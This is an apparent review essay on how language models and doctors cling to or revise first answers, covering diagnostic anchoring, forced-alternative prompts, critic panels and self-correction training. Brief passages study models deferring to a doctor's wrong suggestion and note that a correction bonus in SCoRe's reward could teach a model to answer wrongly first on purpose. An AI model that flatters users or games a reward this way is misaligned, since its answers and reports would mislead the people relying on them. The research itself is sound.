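GPT-4o gave in to the doctor almost every time, so its agreement was almost no help in judging whether the doctor was right. More reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. With more reasoning, it kept about three-quarters of its wrong diagnoses after hearing a correct argument from the doctor, even though the right diagnosis was already on its own list. It is unclear whether GPT-5 resisted because it had already chosen the wrong diagnosis, since no model heard the same argument before choosing.

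The study covers only one handoff, so it can't show a diagnosis gaining acceptance as it travels, but it suggests one way to slow that process. When the doctor's message began with a statement of uncertainty ("I am not confident in my reasoning"), misleading lists no longer hurt GPT-5's performance, and it kept its gain from expert lists. Mandell's "probable" diagnosis lost its stated uncertainty as it passed through the hospital's records.

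### Is "premature closure" an explanation?

GPT-5-mini's behaviour in MINT fits at most half of the clinical definition of premature closure, because it answered early but later corrected about 85% of its errors on MedQA. Answering early is therefore not enough to show premature closure, at least when the model is allowed to revise its answer.

Some tests don't let a model revise its answer. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also revealed cases one finding at a time, but each case ended when the model answered. For each of the 1,050 cases, three other models had agreed on when there was enough evidence to single out the right diagnosis. Qwen3-8B answered before that point in 99.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 24.6%.

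When Feng and colleagues then made models wait until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points in the cases where a model had originally answered too early. Evidently, the models could diagnose many of these patients but had answered too soon. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) likewise reports that models diagnosing psychiatric patients were more accurate when they waited for sufficient information.

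Turning on the models' reasoning mode made them answer too soon even more often, so haste doesn't seem to explain the problem. All seven models that Feng and colleagues tested this way answered too early in at least 94% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, early answers rose from 35.3% to 99.6% of cases, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 13.9%. Perhaps models trained to reason their way to an answer tend to give one whenever they reason, even when they could wait.

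*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes of premature closure. A model may be too confident in its diagnosis, or it may answer despite low confidence because it tends to favour answering. Correcting the first requires more accurate confidence, while correcting the second requires a better rule for when to ask or abstain. The term "premature closure" covers both, so it doesn't identify which one is present.

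Models also make mistakes that waiting for more evidence could not prevent. When Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from MedQA questions, five leading models still chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time. Their mistake was failing to reject the remaining options.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proposes more precise definitions of premature closure and anchoring, which a program can apply to a transcript. A model shows premature closure if it gives a diagnosis before asking about enough of the symptoms needed to establish it, and anchoring if all its questions concern a single wrong diagnosis. In the paper's example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks. The model asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. It misses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness.

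They have not yet compared models on these measures. The definition of anchoring also depends on the outcome, since the same four questions would not count as anchoring if the patient really had a tension headache. The definition of premature closure avoids this problem, because a lucky guess counts as premature too.

If premature closure explains these errors, a model that has to keep going before it answers should do better. That happened in Feng and colleagues' experiment but not in Kesmen and colleagues', where more questions mostly led to more wrong diagnoses. If a model keeps investigating the same hypothesis, a system with a built-in challenger might help more than a longer interview.

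## Forcing alternatives: trials with clinicians and with models

Forcing alternatives means requiring a reasoner to state and test rival answers before keeping the first one. Medical researchers have tried versions of this on doctors, and AI researchers have built it into prompts and into systems where one model challenges the answer. Most of these trials also changed something else, such as how long the reasoner spent or what it could look up.

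### The rule, step by step

The reasoner lists rival answers, works out what each one predicts, looks for facts that fit a rival better than the first answer, and only then chooses.

On the shirt problem, the model has answered 96. If it has to give another reading of the question, it may treat the 20% as a share of the original price, which gives 100. The sale price would be 76.80 if the original price were 96, and 80 if it were 100. The shirt's sale price is 80, so the model should choose 100.

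A model told only to "check your answer" chooses its own check, and it may just redo the multiplication, which comes to 96 whichever answer is right. By Bayes' rule, a fact changes the odds between two answers only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Such facts are easier to find when the model has a specific rival answer, because it can look for where the two disagree.

A wrong alternative can help too. If the only alternative the model produces is 64, the predicted sale prices are 51.20 for 64 and 76.80 for 96. Neither matches the actual sale price of 80, so the right answer must be missing from the list. But a model that picks the closer fit will still answer 96.

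### Teaching doctors about bias

Cognitive forcing strategies are rules that doctors learn to apply to their own thinking, such as looking for a second disease after finding the first. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, compared 145 medical students trained in these strategies with 46 controls during a four-week emergency medicine rotation. The exam included two cases with more than one correct diagnosis, two in which the right diagnosis was uncommon, and two that tested whether the training made students search too much. The researchers found the training ineffective.

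O'Sullivan and Schofield, in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a forcing tool with online cases. A review by Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service, describes what appears to be the same trial and reports no measurable overall effect on bias. In think-aloud interviews, however, participants' reasoning seemed to improve.

*The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016), a wider review, also concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. This makes sense, since a warning about premature closure doesn't give a student other diagnoses to consider. A prompt to avoid anchoring likewise doesn't give a model any alternative answers.

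### A second look

At teaching hospitals in Hamilton, Canada, 47 residents (doctors in specialist training) quickly diagnosed 16 written cases. They were then told to reconsider every diagnosis, without advice on how. This is about as close as a human experiment gets to asking a model to critique its own answer without further guidance.

The residents changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322, and 130 of the 158 completely wrong ones stayed as they were. The residents spent an average of 17 seconds on the second look, compared with 97 on the first reading. GPT-4o was similarly unlikely to revise in Zhan and colleagues' tests, where it accepted more than 85% of its first answers to medical exam questions.

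In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues tested whether doctors need more guidance than this. They gave eight difficult cases to 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss internal medicine exam. Each physician wrote a quick diagnosis, then returned to the case and wrote a final one. One group received no further instructions for the second reading, while the others first had to write down findings that supported their initial diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both.

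| Task on second reading | First diagnosis (0 to 1) | Final diagnosis (0 to 1) | Time on second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds |
| Findings for | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds |
| Findings against | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds |

Accuracy rose significantly overall, and the gains did not differ significantly between groups. Mamede and colleagues conclude that simply returning to the case was enough. That conclusion may be too strong, because the group without instructions gained only 0.02 and the others gained 0.04 to 0.07. The trial could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

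Physicians who listed findings in favour of their first diagnosis improved the most. If confirmation bias were the main obstacle, this task should have helped least. Perhaps any task that makes physicians review the findings gives them a chance to notice one that doesn't fit.

### Comparing rival diagnoses

None of those four groups had to name an alternative diagnosis. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers used a longer procedure called deliberate reflection, which is very close to forced alternatives. Doctors list the findings for and against their first diagnosis, name other plausible diagnoses, analyze each the same way and then choose.

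Mamede and colleagues report that deliberate reflection improved accuracy on complex cases by 40% or more in earlier studies, compared with 22% in their own trial. But reflection took five to seven minutes per case in the earlier studies, while physicians in their trial spent about two minutes on the second reading. The extra time alone might explain the larger gain, even if considering alternative diagnoses didn't help.

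*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) tested the longer procedure on doctors who had recently seen cases that could mislead them. Thirty-six residents evaluated the diagnoses of six cases and then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled an earlier case but had a different diagnosis. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these look-alikes and 2.19 on the other cases. After they reflected on the look-alikes, their score rose to 2.03.

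The first-year residents didn't show this bias and did better on the look-alikes than on the other cases, yet reflection still raised their look-alike score from 2.03 to 2.31. Reflection may therefore improve diagnosis in general, whether or not something has misled the doctor. The experiment also had no group that took a second look without considering rival diagnoses, so it can't show how much the rivals contributed.

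*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* describes a similar experiment, in which 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases hours before diagnosing cases. Mamede and colleagues report that reflection again counteracted the entry's misleading effect.

They also describe a less encouraging experiment by Ilgen and colleagues. Physicians either gave the first diagnosis that seemed plausible, or summarised the case, listed alternatives and only then chose. The second method was no more accurate. Perhaps listing alternatives does little unless doctors also compare them finding by finding. Mamede and colleagues suggest instead that reflection works when doctors re-examine a diagnosis they have already made, and that being careful from the start doesn't have the same effect. If they are right, it makes sense for a self-critique loop to draft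 an answer first and compare alternatives afterwards.

Doctors can also compare rival diseases before they meet the patient. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria had 91 residents in Brazil compare diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents later saw a case of one disease and then a similar-looking case of another. Those who hadn't compared the relevant diseases were twice as likely to misdiagnose the second case as the first disease. This fits Al Essa and colleagues' view that doctors are vulnerable when they don't know which findings distinguish similar diseases.

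### One changed detail in a patient's history

The Einstellung effect is a tendency to apply a familiar solution where it no longer fits. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for it with 5,383 pairs of written cases. The cases in each pair differ only in the findings that decide the diagnosis.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, and a family history of collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

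A model falls into the trap if it diagnoses the control case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the trap case. GPT-5 got 54.3% of control cases right, and it fell into the trap in 51.9% of the pairs where it did so. It diagnosed both cases correctly in only 15.8% of all pairs. The other general and medical models had trap rates of 37% to 66%.

These are first answers, so the errors aren't entrenched. Some may also be fairly reasonable, because Chen and colleagues built the pairs from cases where the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. That probably also explains why even GPT-5 missed nearly half of the control cases.

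The errors fell into three types. In about 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the deciding evidence ("blindness"). In 43%, it mentioned the evidence but analysed it too little ("underthinking"), and in 22% it explained the evidence away ("overthinking"). A critic that only rereads the model's reasoning can't catch the first type, because that reasoning omits the deciding evidence. Asking what a rival diagnosis predicts might catch it by prompting the model to reread the case.

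Their remedy, ECR-Agent, does this with a program built around the model Qwen3-32B. The model proposes five diagnoses and separately lists the patient's findings. The program searches medical databases for findings that distinguish the five. For each disease, it then works out which findings the case should contain if the patient had that disease, rereads the case for them, and deducts points for any it can't find. The full version also has a memory built from 853 training cases, with GPT-5 giving feedback on wrong diagnoses.

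| Version | Control case right | Both cases right | Trap rate | Trap case right when control was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| With structured comparison | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% | 36% |
| With comparison and memory | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 35% |

The last column follows from the first two. The structured comparison helped more with ordinary diagnosis than with the traps, raising accuracy on the control cases by 15 points. Adding the memory lowered the trap rate further, but mostly by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another, and the model was no more likely to solve a trap case whose control it had solved. The comparison between versions is rough because each one solved a different set of control cases.

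Chen and colleagues never tested what happens when only the question about what each disease predicts is removed, so its contribution is unknown. The database searches alone might account for much of the improvement.

Their worked example also shows how such a comparison can be unfair. The program rejects a collapsed lung partly because the case mentions no scan showing one, but it mentions no scan showing an embolism either. Both diagnoses should meet the same standard, and a finding that nobody looked for shouldn't count as absent.

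### Prompts against anchoring

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tried simpler remedies on two small models. Of their 100 questions, 60 first asked whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number. The other 40 gave an irrelevant number, such as where a slot machine had stopped, before asking for a quantity such as a pelican's weight. They counted a question as anchored if the number shifted the answers by a large and statistically significant amount.

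| Added instruction | Questions anchored, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions anchored, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Think carefully about the question | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Rethink the answer and give a more accurate one | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Set independent criteria, then answer again | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Both models were anchored slightly more often when told to rethink, which amounts to one round of self-critique. The increases were only about four and eight questions, so they may be due to chance, but there is no sign that rethinking helped.

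The last instruction asked the model how it would judge the quantity if nobody had supplied a reference value. This resembles forcing alternatives, but it asks for an independent standard rather than rival answers. On the higher-or-lower questions, it reduced anchoring from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. But on questions with irrelevant numbers, anchoring rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. Mentioning "reference values" may have drawn attention to numbers that the models would otherwise have ignored.

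This instruction also allowed the models up to 128 tokens for reasoning, while the standard prompt asked only for a number. The extra reasoning could therefore explain the improvement on the higher-or-lower questions. By comparison, Kraishan's instruction to restate every number reduced anchoring by about a tenth.

### Finding a rival and choosing it

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of considering alternatives alone. It took 100 technical faults from online forums, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start, and scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 against the cause reported in the forum. Direct answers averaged 67.3. When the model had to analyse competing explanations first, without any new information, it averaged 67.5.

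That is discouraging, but the instruction to weigh alternatives barely increased the number of possible causes the model mentioned, from an average of 4.3 in its direct answers to 4.5.

The list was often good enough, too. If the model had always picked the best cause on it, the average score would have been 81.0 instead of 67.5. Another method, Tree of Thoughts, considered 21 causes per case. Its best candidates averaged 84.0, but its final choices averaged 61.5. Lopez and colleagues similarly found GPT-5 keeping wrong diagnoses although the right one was on its own list. In some of the technical cases, however, the initial description may have lacked the fact needed to choose correctly.

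Marozzo and Liò's own system gets such facts from the user. One of its roles names an observation that would weaken the leading explanation, then asks about it. If the pump might have either a faulty pressure switch or a worn starting capacitor, the system can ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which counts against the switch. The system doesn't treat the hum as a fact until the user reports it.

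The full system scored 79.2, compared with 74.0 without this critique. But the critique also changes the questions the system asks, so the difference reflects both doubting the leading explanation and gathering better evidence.

### Giving one role the job of objecting

Other systems use a devil's advocate. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, as Marozzo and Liò describe it, has a "Dr. Challenger" that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Other roles list possible diagnoses, choose informative tests and control costs, so the accuracy of the whole system doesn't show how much the challenger contributes. Measuring that would require running the system without the challenger, on the same budget for tests.

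In *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026), an "Angel" argues for a diagnosis while a "Devil" looks for contrary evidence and overlooked diseases. A judge then keeps, changes or discards the diagnosis. The debate takes place only if the judge has already found the diagnosis ambiguous. This saves computation, but confident errors skip the debate, even though they most need a devil's advocate.

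Another part of the system may catch some of those errors earlier. Before looking at a test result, the model must state what it expects to find. A result that conflicts sharply with this expectation triggers a new plan. Like the debate, this check is one of many components, including a patient profile and a search through possible lines of investigation.

*MAR* (Multi-Agent Reflexion; Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced Reflexion's single critic with several. For questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the critics included a Skeptic, which challenged every assumption and looked for other interpretations. GPT-3.5 played all the roles. The system answered 47 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 44 for Reflexion, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

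On programming problems, the score rose from 76.4% to 82.6%. However, the new system had three attempts at each problem, while the Reflexion runs, as the researchers describe them, allowed only two. The new system also made about three times as many calls to the model. The debate began only after an evaluator had marked an answer wrong, so the critics had external feedback and never had to decide whether an answer needed changing.

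### What the rule can cost

That evaluator sometimes made mistakes, and one of them shows what can happen when a system is forced to seek an alternative to a correct answer. Asked for a brewery headquartered in Escondido, California, the system answered "Stone Brewing Co." The evaluator rejected this because the answer key listed "Stone Brewing". On its fifth attempt, the system was still searching for a different brewery, and it ran out of steps without giving an answer.

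Debate also seems to have reduced the number of correct answers on MedEinst. Chen and colleagues tested two debate systems built on Qwen3-32B. Accuracy on the control cases fell from 40.3% for the model alone to 29.7% and 32.1% with debate. The agents apparently talked each other out of correct diagnoses, or never reached them. Such losses matter more for a strong model, because it gets more cases right on its own. The trap rates changed less, falling from 43.5% to 40.3% and 41.7%, although Chen and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

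A model can also follow the rule by proposing an alternative that is easy to reject. On the shirt problem, it could propose 64, point out that an original price can't be lower than the sale price, and return to 96. The transcript would then include a considered alternative, which could make 96 harder to give up in the next round. Having the model name the deciding fact before it judges either answer might help, but GPT-5's "overthinking" errors suggest that a model can still explain away a fact it has correctly identified.

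A model generates rival explanations from the same knowledge as its first answer. If it lacks the information that a clot in a deep vein can lead to a pulmonary embolism, it may list embolism but have no basis for choosing it. New evidence can fill some gaps. When Marozzo and Liò stopped their system from adding causes in response to the user's answers, the average score of its best candidates fell from 89.2 to 79.3. An intrinsic loop receives no such answers, though a different model acting as critic might supply a missing rival.

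### What a clean trial would compare

A clean trial would keep the information and the amount of reasoning constant. The model would answer a set of questions, and the researchers would keep both its right and its wrong answers. It would then answer each question again in four ways:

| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | Check the answer and revise it | Solve the problem afresh and check the result |
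| Forced alternatives | Compare the answer with rivals, then choose | List possible answers, compare them, then choose |

The hidden-answer column is needed to distinguish two ways forced alternatives could help. They could be a better method for solving problems, or they could reduce the influence of the first answer.

Suppose the model starts with 100 wrong answers. With an ordinary check, it corrects 15 when the first answer is visible and 40 when it is hidden, so entrenchment prevents 25 corrections. If forcing alternatives raises these numbers to 35 and 60, the model corrects more errors but the gap is still 25. If forcing alternatives raises only the first number, to 38, it removes nearly all the entrenchment. The trial would also report how often right answers become wrong, both with the first answer visible and with it hidden, because a rule that makes every answer easier to abandon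 would reduce the gap too.

Another group could list alternatives without comparing them, to test whether listing alone has an effect. The researchers could also add the right answer to some of the lists. This would be external feedback, but it would distinguish models that can't generate the right answer from models that generate it and reject it.

The simplest version with doctors would add a fifth group to the *Think Twice* trial. Its members would have to name and compare rival diagnoses, and every group would get the same time for the second reading.

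## Independent checks, outside evidence and training to revise

A model that must compare alternatives still relies only on its own knowledge, and usually its first answer is still in its context. Other remedies change what the critic sees, use a different critic, add outside evidence, or train the model to revise.

### A review in a new session

The simplest of these remedies is to paste the finished work into a new session and ask for a review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean, including short programs, software tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. One script, for example, credited OpenAI with a standard that Anthropic created.

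Claude reviewed the pieces under four conditions, with three runs of each. F1 combines the share of findings that matched a planted error with the share of planted errors found.

| What the reviewer saw | Findings that matched | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
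| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session did significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = .004). Its small lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = .26). The reviewer that also saw the original request did slightly worse than the one that saw only the work, but the difference was not quite significant.

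The first version of the paper made stronger claims. Song later found that 92% of the descriptions of findings in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Song excluded that run because the descriptions may not have been the model's own output. Without it, two of the three advantages were no longer significant.

Song concludes that a second review is worth doing only in a new session. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because no new session followed an earlier review. The reviews were also in Korean in the original sessions and in English in the new ones. This may have helped the new sessions if Claude reasons better in English, but it may also have hurt them, because the scoring program compared their findings with descriptions in Korean.

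The planted errors are also a weak test of entrenchment because Claude did not reach them through its own reasoning. Hiding the conversation may therefore matter more for its real mistakes. *The Self-Correction Illusion* found that moving a false claim out of a model's recorded thoughts made the model more likely to reject it explicitly, but had little effect on final answers.

Song's paper itself shows what a new session can miss. Song had new sessions review the draft, and they found 25 errors, including wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. But the first published version said that the new session had ranked first in all three runs, when it had done so in only one, and attributed figures to Tsui that aren't in Tsui's paper. A reviewer would need the experiment's records and the cited paper to be sure of catching those mistakes.

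### A panel that can't see the disputed answers

Shen and Yao's method again compares a model's answer partway through its reasoning with its final one, and keeps the answer if the two match. If they differ, three outside models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini) solve the question without seeing either answer or each other's work. If at least two of them agree on a third answer, the method uses it. Otherwise, it chooses whichever of the two original answers got more votes.

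To explain when such a panel helps, they define a truth margin for each question. Let p be the panel's average chance of giving the right answer, which is also that answer's expected share of the votes. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes to wrong answers. If a fraction κ of those wrong votes goes to the most popular wrong answer, its expected share is κ(1 − p), so

truth margin = p − κ(1 − p)

The margin is positive when p is greater than κ / (1 + κ). If the votes are independent, adding more makes the answer with the largest expected share increasingly likely to win. This answer is the right one if the margin is positive and the popular wrong one if it is negative.

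Suppose each of three models has a 40% chance of solving the shirt problem. In the first panel, every model that is wrong answers 96 instead of 100. All the wrong votes coincide, so κ is 1 and the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In the second panel, one model answers 96 when it is wrong, another answers 64, and the third answers 400 because it takes 80 to be 20% of the price. κ is then 1/3, and the margin is 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2.

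With one vote per model, the right answer, 100, gets a majority 35.2% of the time in either panel. The wrong answer, 96, gets a majority the rest of the time in the first panel, while no wrong answer can get a majority in the second. Adding votes makes the first panel less accurate, and the right answer would win only about 17% of the time with 21 votes.

Repeated attempts by one model can resemble the first panel, since many of the wrong attempts may agree. Showing the panel an answer can have a similar effect by leading several members to vote for it. In one of Shen and Yao's examples, four models exchange answers to a puzzle about escaping from a tower. Two start with the right answer and two with the same wrong one. After reading each other's work, both models that were right switch to the wrong answer and one of the others switches to the right one, so the wrong answer wins three to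 one.

Accuracy rose with the hidden-answer panel in 12 of 14 combinations of two base models and seven sets of questions. The largest gain that the panel can explain was on MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from several passages. Qwen3-4B's accuracy there rose from 59% to 66%, or 21 more right answers out of 300. The two exceptions were on competition maths, where the base models already scored at least 96%. One score stayed the same and the other fell by a single problem.

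The panel can't be responsible for all of the gains. On GPQA-Diamond, 198 difficult science questions, Qwen3-4B got 17 more right with the method than with ordinary reasoning. But its two answers differed on only about 2% of the questions, so the panel's choice affected only about four. The ordinary score probably came from a separate run. Without GPQA-Diamond, the average gain for Qwen3-4B falls from about 3 points to about 2.

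The evidence also doesn't fully show whether outside models help because they make different errors or because they are more capable. When Shen and Yao replaced the outside models with three fresh attempts by Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the disputed MuSiQue questions fell from 54.7% to 24.5%. On another set of questions that combine facts from several documents, the mixed panel was right about every disputed question that the Qwen panel got right, as one would expect if the outside models simply knew more. Three attempts by the strongest outside model would be a fairer comparison.

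### Feedback from a program that tests the plan

A critic can do more with external feedback. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write plans for problems such as stacking blocks in a given order or loading a ferry. They trained a separate copy to repair those plans.

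The critique comes from a plan validator called VAL, a program that carries out the actions one at a time from the starting position. If an action is impossible, VAL reports which condition was missing and why. The plan may have no action that produces the condition, the action that produces it may come too late, or another action may undo it too soon. For example, if a plan placed one block on another before picking it up, VAL would report that "pick up" has to come first, and the repair model would move that action.

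The results for the 480 test problems, worked out from the reported percentages, were:

| Repair round | Valid plans afterwards | Invalid plans repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 392 (81.7%) | – |
| 1 | 409 (85.2%) | 17 of 88 (19%) |
| 2 | 424 (88.3%) | 15 of 71 (21%) |
| 3 | 436 (90.8%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

The recovery rate stayed at about one in five. It would normally fall as the easier errors disappeared, but a long plan can contain several faults, and fixing one may make the next easier to fix.

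This loop can't produce harmful flips, because it stops as soon as VAL accepts a plan and the researchers also use VAL to score the plans. On most benchmarks, using the scorer this way would be like giving the model the answer key. But VAL needs only the rules of the problem, so a planner in real use could rely on it in the same way.

With ordinary prompting and no extra training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 32.9% of the problems when it reasoned step by step and 34.8% with self-critique. The trained model solved 81.7% before any repairs and 90.8% after them, so the gap between 34.8% and 90.8% is weak evidence about the effect of feedback. Changing only the faulty part of the plan added 9.2 points over three rounds, compared with 6.7 for rewriting the whole plan. Both methods received comparable feedback, so this comparison doesn't show how much the program's detailed diagnosis contributed.

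### Checking each step against documents

Few questions come with a program that can test the answer. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang's *SAFE* (2026) checks reasoning against written passages instead. A model must answer questions that require several facts by stating one fact at a time, such as who directed a film. After each step, a separately trained verifier looks for support in the passages. If it finds none, it explains the problem and suggests a correction before the model continues.

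The researchers tested five models on 3,000 questions. These are the average accuracies, with the results for three of the models:

| Model writing the answer | No checking | Checks its own steps | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |

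In the last row, the verifier is also a version of Qwen3-8B, trained on 11,500 examples of good and faulty steps. Qwen3-8B lost accuracy when it checked itself but gained 5.7 points when the trained verifier checked it. Evidently, the critic doesn't have to be a different kind of model if it has learned what to check.

The verifier may be doing much of the solving, though. The five models scored between 66.6% and 80.7% without it and between 84.3% and 86.3% with it, a suspiciously narrow range. Llama's accuracy was 77.9% instead of 85.4% when the verifier diagnosed errors without advising how to fix them.

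In these tests, the model already had all the passages in its prompt, so the verifier added no new documents. In a smaller experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to detect the gap and write a search query. Three models averaged 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with the passages it found.

### Why training can teach a model to repeat itself

Another option is to train the model itself to revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of wrong and corrected solutions. This made it less likely to spoil right answers but hardly better at fixing wrong ones. When they added pairs in which both solutions were right, revision no longer changed whether any answer was right, and accuracy stayed at 55.0%.

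A model trained on a fixed collection of old mistakes may not learn to fix the ones it makes now. Reinforcement learning can solve this problem by rewarding the model's own new attempts, but the model can then earn full reward on the training questions either by improving its second answer or by giving the best first answer it can and repeating it. The second strategy is easier to learn, and ordinary reinforcement learning mostly produced it.

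Their method, SCoRe, discourages repetition in two stages. The first stage rewards right second answers while a penalty keeps the first answers close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore can't earn more by improving its first answer and copying it. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (second answer's score − first answer's score)

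A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, a recovery adds a bonus of 2, a harmful flip subtracts 2, and repeating an answer adds nothing. A wrong answer followed by a right one therefore scores 3 in total, while two right answers score only 2. That could teach a model to give a wrong answer first and then correct it.

The results showed little sign of that. The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for one revision. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the researchers trained a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro.

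| Test | First answer right | Revised answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Maths, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

On maths, SCoRe mainly trained the model to leave right answers unchanged. The model corrected only 29 of its 200 wrong answers. The programming results are more encouraging because the recovery rate nearly doubled.

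Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with separate attempts at an equal computing budget, a comparison that many studies of self-critique omit. With 32 solutions per maths problem, a majority vote over separate attempts raised the trained model's accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the budget for first attempts and half to revise them raised it by 10.5 points. But SCoRe trained the model for only one round of revision, and later rounds may work less well.

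### A small set of worked critiques

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ordinary training on examples, some of which included a written critique. A strong model solved each problem, was told whether its solution was right, and then criticised it. If the solution was wrong, the strong model also revised it, and the researchers kept the example only if the new answer was right. They added ordinary solutions, for a total of 1,730 training examples.

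After this training, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could criticise and revise their own answers without being told whether those answers were correct. In each round, the model received the question and a summary of its latest solution, without the earlier drafts or most of the reasoning. It stopped when it judged the answer correct in its critique or reached a fixed limit.

On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 57.3% before any revision, 62.7% after one round and about 66% after three. The larger model scored 77.7% before revision and 79.8% after one round, then stopped improving. It had scored 72.1% before training, so most of its gain came from better first answers. Xu and colleagues report that the smaller model's score on GPQA rose from 20.7% to 44.4%. Random guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%, so the original model must often have failed to give a usable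 answer. Some of the gain may come from giving usable answers more often.

The scores are reported without recovery and harm rates, so we can't tell whether the critiques found many errors or the second pass just gave the model another attempt with a useful summary to work from.

### Learning when to give way

The newest of these training methods focuses on whether to keep or change an answer. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), a model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against that answer, even if it looks right. It then judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives its final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and correct judgements, and penalises abandoning a correct answer or rejecting a correct objection.

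Abbasloo and Cheng tested the trained models against 17 opponents, including much stronger models. The table shows how often the models ended with the right answer when exactly one side had been right at first:

| Model | Model right, opponent wrong | Model wrong, opponent right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% |
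| Gemma-2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% |

The training made both models much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Qwen now fails to correct nearly half of its wrong answers when an opponent gives it the right one. GPT-5 showed a similar trade-off when Lopez and colleagues had doctors argue with it.

Training made Qwen more selective about which answers it kept. A model that ignored its opponents would keep right and wrong answers equally often. Qwen's odds of keeping a right answer were 6.0 times its odds of keeping a wrong one before training and 9.1 times afterwards. Still, the main change was that it kept its answers more often, whether right or wrong. Based on the figures in the table, the trained Qwen does better than the original only if it is right in more than about 46% of such disagreements. A critic with test results may well be right more often than the model it is correcting,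 and the training could then make the model do worse.

Abbasloo and Cheng also reran SCoRe. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen's final accuracy after facing its own objections was 50.0% without training, 53.2% with SCoRe and 55.9% with their method. SCoRe gained accuracy through better first answers and did not improve Qwen's handling of other models' objections. Training with objections from a larger model worked no better than training with Qwen's own.

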